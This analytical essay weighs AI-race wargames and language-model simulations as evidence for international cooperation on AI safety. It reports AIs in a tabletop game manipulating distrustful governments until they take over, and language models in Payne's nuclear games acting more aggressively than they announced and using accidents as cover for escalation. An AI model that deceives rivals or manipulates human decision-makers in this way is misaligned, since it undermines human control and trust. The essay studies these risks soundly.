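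The same players said the attack would be an act of war if China had carried it out. The United States would have to respond forcefully and get ready to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They thought this would be very difficult to do while working closely with China, so the choice of response depended on finding out who had attacked.

Suppose sharing information with China is worth 10 to the United States if a rogue AI is responsible, and −30 if China is. Mobilising against China is worth −10 if a rogue AI is responsible, and 10 if China is. Sharing is better only if the government thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that a rogue AI is responsible. A government that put the odds at 50–50 would mobilise, and China would see American forces preparing for war just when both countries most needed to cooperate.

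A briefing removed the doubt in the game, but in a real crisis each government would have to reach its own conclusion and then persuade the other. If the agents had come from an American company, China might well suspect that the United States had released them on purpose. Even the players who wanted China's help asked for ways to deter it from taking advantage of the crisis.

Some measures were worth taking whoever was to blame. The players mentioned strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. These measures protect one country without threatening another, like the bars on the householder's windows in Jervis's example.

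An accident can drive rivals further apart if everyone knows whose system went wrong. Between August 2023 and November 2024, Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a game about a US-China crisis over Taiwan. Its players came from government, the armed forces, industry and universities, and had to decide how to use a new AI tool, according to the archive entry by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*.

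*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account of a Hoover wargame, describes what can go wrong with such tools. The participant was on the Chinese side, which was trying to be careful, but an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those on board. American politicians called for revenge, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and China and the United States were soon close to war. These events were scripted, so they are not evidence of how players behave. It is plausible, though, that when a malfunction kills only one side's soldiers, that side will blame the other before the two see the malfunction as a shared threat.

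### An accident that advertises a weapon

A disaster can also show people what a technology can do. In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI system helped create, causing a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants.

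Even an accident as serious as a pandemic did not settle the case for restraint. The participants debated whether it would be more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better monitoring for new diseases, with early warning of outbreaks.

That choice makes sense for advisers to a single government. A country can start building an early warning system without anyone's permission, and the system is also useful against natural diseases. Restrictions on AI models work less well if other countries keep offering the same capabilities. The exercises therefore give only weak support to the idea that an accident leads to restraint. An accident may lead first to better defences, which are easier to agree on.

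### Why it matters which side is worried

RAND's sessions end with a recommendation, while the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, runs a tabletop exercise that continues until somebody wins. Players represent governments, AI companies and people working on safety. One player represents the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random and may be harmless, dangerous or a mixture.

A participant in two of these games has published a short account of them. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was worried and competent, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable, while everyone else behaved roughly as the players thought they would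 in real life. The AIs won that game easily.

These are two anecdotes from games that differed in more than one way, but the player's explanation is worth taking seriously. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries, so if the talks fail it can probably win the race, though at some risk that AI takes over. China's prospects without a deal are much worse, so it is happy to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. In the second game China had little to offer in return. It could not even persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

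In an invented example, the United States and China can divide a safe future worth 100 points. If they race, AI may take over, leaving both with nothing. Otherwise, the United States wins 90 per cent of the time and China 10 per cent. A pause prevents a takeover, but the delay removes 10 points, leaving 90 to share.

If the United States thinks a takeover is 30 per cent likely, racing is worth 63 points to it. Racing is never worth more than 10 points to China. The United States can therefore offer China 20 points and keep 70, which leaves both better off than racing.

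If the United States thinks a takeover is only 2 per cent likely, it values racing at about 88 points and will offer China no more than 2. If China thinks a takeover is 30 per cent likely, it expects 7 points from racing and will reject that offer. China would accept 2 points only if it thought a takeover was more than 80 per cent likely.

According to the 2020 paper, agreements come more easily when players are well disposed, but it doesn't specify which players. The two AI Futures games suggest that the leading player's goodwill matters most, because that player has the most to give up and can do the most to get others to cooperate. In the second game, China was ahead on safety and eager for a deal, but neither was enough to secure one.

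Time was also short, because the second game began about nine months before superintelligence. One person involved thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to rerun the scenario with China pushing for a deal earlier. So the result may partly reflect one team's choices and the late start.

The account also gives a reason for cooperation that the formal models leave out: two governments that distrust each other are easier for AIs to manipulate, since each is ready to believe the worst about the other. The AIs in the second game used every conflict between humans to further their own goals. They were extremely persuasive, and anyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up. The player was unsure whether real AI systems would be as persuasive.

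At one point somebody destroyed many of the world's data centres with conventional missiles. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month's production of new chips was now larger relative to the remaining stock. If the world's stock of chips equals 24 months of Taiwan's production, one more month adds about 4 per cent. If an attack destroys three-quarters of the stock, the same month's production adds about 17 per cent. Attacks on data centres can therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories.

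### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders, which lets them record every decision and the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Payne (2026) mentions two early studies in *AI Arms and Influence*. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models and experts agreed on much, but the models were more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

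Payne, of King's College London, wanted to study longer games in which players could build a reputation. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025. Each pair of models played six games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war. The two sides competed over territory, and every game had a winner.

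No model chose any of the eight available concessions in about 650 decisions. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 7 per cent of actions. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of 42 cases, counting each game once for each side. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident built into the game escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

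Payne offers two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have made it easier for the models to escalate than to give in, or they may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game had a winner, so even a nuclear war did not count as a defeat for both sides. In Intelligence Rising, everybody can lose, which gives players a selfish reason for restraint.

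Threats did not work well either. Opponents stepped back after only 25 per cent of moves at the nuclear level, and after 18 per cent of moves at least as serious as using a tactical nuclear weapon. This is a discouraging result for plans such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which rely on threats to restrain rivals. But these games began in a crisis, and deterrence is mostly meant to prevent crises.

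### What a deadline did

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine did not. The difference between the two sets was greatest for GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the highest level of escalation it reached in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to just beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

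The last-round argument predicts that a losing player will tend to escalate on the final turn, because there is no later turn in which to suffer for it. Suppose victory is worth 100 points and defeat 0, and the losing player has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it stays restrained and a 40 per cent chance if it launches a nuclear attack. Restraint is then worth 5 points on average, and the attack 40. If the rules took 100 points from both sides after any nuclear attack, attacking would be worth −60 and the player would hold back.

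If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would still produce a split at least this lopsided in GPT-5.2's results about 6 per cent of the time. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that other features of those scenarios may have had some effect. Still, the pattern fits reports from Intelligence Rising that the losing side attacked in the endgame. It also suggests that a fixed end date can endanger an agreement if one side expects to be behind when the date arrives.

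### When a good reputation backfired

In Payne's games, a rival's past good behaviour was often a poor guide to what it did next, so the trust that an early start is supposed to give rivals time to build may be misplaced.

At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, which included nuclear threats, it did so only 27 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had said. Its behaviour when little was at stake was therefore a poor guide to what it did later. Its opponents had a record of these mismatches but still failed to adjust.

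Opponents predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint. In games without a deadline they were right, so they could push forward safely. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and had predicted a conventional attack.

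Trust between rivals did not have the same effect in every game. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4. When GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was just as high, but the game lasted all 40 turns. The effect of trust depended on what each side trusted the other to do. A player who believes that its rival will carry out threats is in a very different position from one who believes that its rival will keep promises.

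An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) had similar results. They had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them among hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against those who defected. As in Axelrod's tournaments, a willingness to cooperate was not enough without some way to respond to defection.

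The lesson for AI agreements is that small early promises are useful mainly if they establish inspections or habits of communication that still work when the stakes rise. A government that has faithfully shared minor safety results for five years may behave differently when it is about to finish transformative AI.

### Accidents that only one side understood

Payne also built accidents into the game by having the rules occasionally replace a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, while the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one accident.

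In their written reasoning, players sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity rather than as a reason to calm things down. In one case, Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its territorial gains.

This is consistent with what Avin and colleagues said about accidents, because they meant an event that everyone recognises as dangerous. But it does show how important that recognition is. If a government's AI system attacks a rival by mistake and the government says nothing, the rival sees only an attack. A standing promise to report such accidents, of the kind the Paris Call encourages, would therefore be valuable if rivals could check whether the reports were true.

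### Language models as rival AI companies

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, a small project by DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L (2026), resembles an AI race more closely than a nuclear crisis does. In it, four language models play the companies that made them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, money and influence, and each turn represents a year.

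Companies cooperated more in games where they exchanged more messages, and DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L judged informally that AI was better aligned with human interests in those games. But the companies were always free to talk, so those that exchanged the most messages may already have been readier to cooperate. The designers would have to switch off communication in some games at random to find out whether it helps.

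The type of shock also mattered. After a breakthrough in AI safety, the companies tended to become more open with one another, which fits the idea that even competitors can benefit from sharing safety research. When a government nationalised AI development, the companies tended to hoard resources and compete harder. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, nationalisation made coordination easier. Nationalisation may help only if the governments that take over are willing to cooperate.

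The games lasted just three turns, too few to show whether any of this cooperation would have survived. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L suggest running them for 10 to 50 turns, which would be a useful test because agreements in Intelligence Rising tended to fail near the end.

### The 2020 finding, point by point

The table shows how each simulation bears on the main parts of the finding. A dash means the simulation did not test that part. None of them tested whether a common threat leads players to excuse earlier espionage or sabotage.

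| Simulation | Safety cooperation improves outcomes | Restraint improves outcomes | An early start helps | Goodwill helps | A common threat helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | – | – | – | – | Supports, for players who put safety first |
| Robot Insurgency | – | – | – | – | Supports, once players know the cause |
| Viral Uplift | – | – | – | – | Unclear: players disagreed about restricting AI |
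| AI Futures games | Supports (two games) | – | Weakly supports | Supports for the leader, not for the follower | Weakly supports: one side's fear was not enough |
| Language models in nuclear crises | – | Contradicts, if only one side is restrained | Contradicts, if trust is all that time brings | Contradicts, if rivals can exploit it | – |
| Language models as AI companies | Weakly supports | – | – | – | – |

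## How far the results of these games can be trusted

People who cite Intelligence Rising in favour of an AI agreement may be making three separate claims: that cooperation helped the players, that it would help in the real world, and that real leaders would choose it. Evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence from role-play | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
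| Cooperation helped players | What the facilitators remember | The rules, and the facilitators' rulings |
| Cooperation would help in the real world | Very little | How dangerous advanced AI is, and whether a disaster would hit everyone |
| Real leaders would cooperate | What players chose, and how well role-play has forecast other decisions | How closely the players and the stakes resemble the real ones |

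### Who ran the games and who played them

The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the articles about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this meant "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent evidence. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a session in which reckless racing ended well would have worked against that purpose.

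Players could attempt almost anything, and the facilitator decided whether it worked. When teams paused development, for example, the facilitator had to judge how safe their systems were afterwards. A facilitator who believes that pauses work will tend to rule that the systems became safer, so the observation that pauses often prevented a catastrophe may partly reflect that belief.

The records of the games are incomplete. After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form recording the main events and rating 11 themes, including agreements between states or companies, but facilitators did this for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Otherwise they relied on memory, in some cases of games played almost four years earlier, and a game in which a broken treaty led to nuclear war is easier to remember than one in which little went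 wrong.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not publish a count of how often games with and without an agreement ended well. Even a count from all 17 forms would be weak evidence about whether agreements help. If five of six games with an agreement had ended well, against four of 11 without one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time.

The players were also unusual. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, although two of the four teams in the game are Chinese.

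Players who work on AI risk are probably more willing to slow down than most presidents or chief executives, so the games may overstate how easily leaders would reach an agreement. Yet agreements to slow down were rare, at least one team usually broke them, and no team delayed deployment at the end. These failures are more convincing than the successes because the players' willingness to slow down cannot explain them, though the low stakes of a game might. Still, anyone drafting a real treaty would be wise to assume that some parties will cheat, even if all of them fear the technology.

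### How the rules reward cooperation

In Intelligence Rising, one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone, and hostile acts between the United States and China lower a stability score that all the teams share. These rules make safety cooperation and restraint valuable from the start of the game.

Other rules would give different results. In this example, two teams each deploy a system that is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and then one team improves its system to 90 per cent.

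| Rule | Team's chance of a good ending | After the rival's improvement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe system ruins everyone | 64% | 72% | 8 points |
| An unsafe system ruins only its owner | 80% | 80% | None |
| One safe system can contain an unsafe one | 96% | 98% | 2 points |

The rule also determines whether a team should hold back when a rival is certain to deploy. Under the game's rule, a second system adds to the danger. If a safe system could contain an unsafe one, the second system would instead raise the chance of a good ending from 80 to 96 per cent.

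Readers who expect an uncontrolled AI to take over the world will find the game's rule realistic. Those who think of AI failures as product defects will prefer the second rule, and those who trust AI to defend against AI will prefer the third. Playing more games cannot show who is right, because the designers choose the rule.

The 2020 finding predates the formal conditions for a shared loss, so those conditions cannot have produced it. But the people who judged how the early games ended then wrote the rules for the 43 later games, so those games are not an independent test of the finding.

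The rules do not determine whether players will notice the advantage of cooperating and act on it, so we might learn something about that from role-play.

### Role-play as a way of forecasting decisions

Avin and colleagues defended their method partly by citing evidence that role-play can forecast real decisions. Much of that evidence comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong who co-wrote the first model of the AI race).

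*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real disputes had turned out. Role-players, mostly university students, each received one role and acted out the dispute in a group until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Other people read about the dispute and predicted the outcome on their own, and 21 game theorists made predictions by email. All of them chose from a short list of possible decisions.

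Role-play was right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the people judging alone 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. One of the six cases, about a drug company's board, had no opposing party in the room, and the game theorists did better than the role-players on that case. A follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), left it out and added three new disputes.

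| Dispute | Chance | People judging alone | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
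| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play gave the most accurate forecasts in all eight disputes, and the most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of them. Imagining the other side's position is apparently not enough. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to predict decisions in nine conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation, but this did not improve accuracy. Some participants were postgraduates at a naval college, whom the researchers counted as experts. Groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

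In the steel company case, Green matched players to roles in some groups, with "natural leaders" as chairmen and people good with numbers in the financial roles. Five of those eight groups predicted correctly, as did five of the nine that Green cast at random. This is encouraging for Intelligence Rising, because it suggests that players need not be real presidents.

Critics of the 2002 study, including Ido Erev and Paul Goodwin, suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that such concerns did not threaten the conclusion. He later chose the three new disputes to match types that game theorists had tried to predict. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that the study's biases favoured game theory. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues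 had collected much of the data that Green used.

Green acknowledges more serious limits. Eight disputes is a small sample, nobody can show that they are typical, and in most cases the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the dispute was over. There is also no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, and in the 2002 study they spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each dispute. The results therefore don't show that role-play is more reliable than a formal model such as Fudenberg and Koh's.

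### Why a new technology is harder

Only one of Green's eight disputes was between governments. Syria had built a dam on the Euphrates, Iraq had threatened to bomb it, and both armies were massing at the border. Nine of the ten role-play groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. They had to predict only one decision, and everyone understood the main features of the situation, including what a dam does and what would happen if somebody bombed it.

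A game about AI involves a long chain of decisions, each of which affects the next. If a game had a 62 per cent chance of correctly predicting the main decision in each of six rounds, and the errors were independent, it would predict all six correctly only about 6 per cent of the time.

The larger difficulty is that players cannot discover facts about a technology by role-playing. Students can learn how angry nurses respond to a low offer by playing them, but not whether a future AI system will obey its owner, so the facilitator has to supply an answer.

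Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits the study of AI because the changes will be large and the parties are in conflict, both of which make it hard to extrapolate from the past. This is a good reason to prefer role-play to extrapolation, but even the best available method may be wrong most of the time.

Repeating a game can reduce some errors. If each run is right 62 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 independent runs will be right about 80 per cent of the time. But repetition will not correct a mistaken belief about AI that the same facilitators bring to every game.

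The designers' predictions have a mixed record. They made AI advance faster in the game than they expected, partly to startle players, and by 2024 they found the pace had been surprisingly accurate. But they included start-ups only as occasional shocks, and start-ups went on to build many of the most innovative systems. The industry's response to the break-ins of 2026 loosely fits what the 2020 paper said about accidents.

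Role-play's record therefore bears mostly on what leaders would choose. On that question the later games give a discouraging forecast.

### What a game can show without predicting anything

A single game can reveal a danger planners had missed, even if nobody knows how likely it is. In Intelligence Rising, teams sometimes spent years on careful safety work and then lost everything to a theft on the last turn. A government can strengthen its security without first estimating how often such thefts would happen.

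Experts may also dismiss a possibility until they see people act it out, and sometimes even afterwards. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a rival, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new competitors. According to Green, the players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the exercise. A manager there later said the exercise had "foretold the future", as the company learned to its detriment.

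These games are a poor guide to probability. As a rule of thumb in the free-play games, about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought a real leader had only a 10 per cent chance of doing. This helps to expose unusual dangers, but it means that the share of games ending in war is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a war.

The most informative results may be those that changed the designers' minds, because they are less likely than expected results to have been produced by the designers' earlier beliefs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, became much more worried about a war over AI and stopped expecting everyone to contribute equally to safety research.

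### Whether the models are independent support

Several formal models also lead to the conclusion that rivals should cooperate on safety. The models have no facilitators, dice or enthusiastic players, so these can't explain why the models and the games agree. This agreement supports the argument that rivals should cooperate because a disaster would harm them all.

The agreement among these games is much weaker support for the idea that a disaster would hurt all sides, because the models assume this too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits whoever causes it. The games no longer agree without such an assumption, as in Root's early versions, where the two powers sabotage each other.

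Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely, and each independent piece of support triples the claim's odds. One piece raises the estimate to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90. If both pieces rest on the same assumption, the second may add nothing, in which case the estimate should stay at 75.

Both lines of work also came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom worked there when they published the first model of the race, and the institute later hosted the workshops where the team built the structured game.

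The evidence on why cooperation breaks down comes from more independent sources. The theory of repeated games predicts trouble near a known last round even when there is no shared disaster, and facilitators saw agreements collapse in the endgame. The language models in Payne's games, which had different rules and a different designer, also tended to escalate when they faced a deadline.

### An experiment that could test the finding

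Researchers could test the three conditions in the 2020 finding by assigning them to games at random. They can't easily assign personalities, but they could use the briefing to give players in some games roles that call for goodwill. A short test beforehand would help researchers spread naturally cooperative players evenly across the games.

| Condition | Half of the games | The other half |
|---|---|---|
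| Early start | Teams may discuss AI agreements from round 1 | They may do so only from round 4, with the same total time for talks |
| Goodwill | The briefing describes leaders who value the other country's welfare | The briefing describes leaders who care only about their own |
| Common threat | An AI system causes a serious accident in round 3 | An earthquake does similar damage in round 3 |

The earthquake would show whether any dramatic interruption has the same effect as an AI accident. In every game, one side would also learn in round 2 that its rival had stolen its research. If victims retaliated less often after the accident than after the earthquake, that would support the claim that a common threat leads players to excuse hostile acts.

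The three conditions can combine in eight ways, so running each combination four times under each of the three rules about unsafe systems would take 96 games. People who did not design the game should facilitate it, following written guidance when they rule on unusual actions. Outsiders who did not know what the experiment was testing would read a record of each game and score how it ended.

If one condition raised the share of games with an agreement from 30 to 60 per cent, the experiment would have about an 87 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The chance would be only about 53 per cent if the share rose to 50 per cent. With ten players a game, researchers would need 960 people and, if the games lasted as long on average as the earlier ones, about 450 hours of play.

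These games would test what leads players to agree, but teams that choose to cooperate may differ from the rest in other ways. To test whether cooperation itself improves the ending, researchers could run a second set of games and start a random half of them with a binding safety agreement. If the agreement helped only under the rule that one unsafe system ruins everyone, the 2020 finding would hold only where that rule is true. If early talks led to more agreements under all three rules, governments would have a reason to start negotiating before they know which rule is true.
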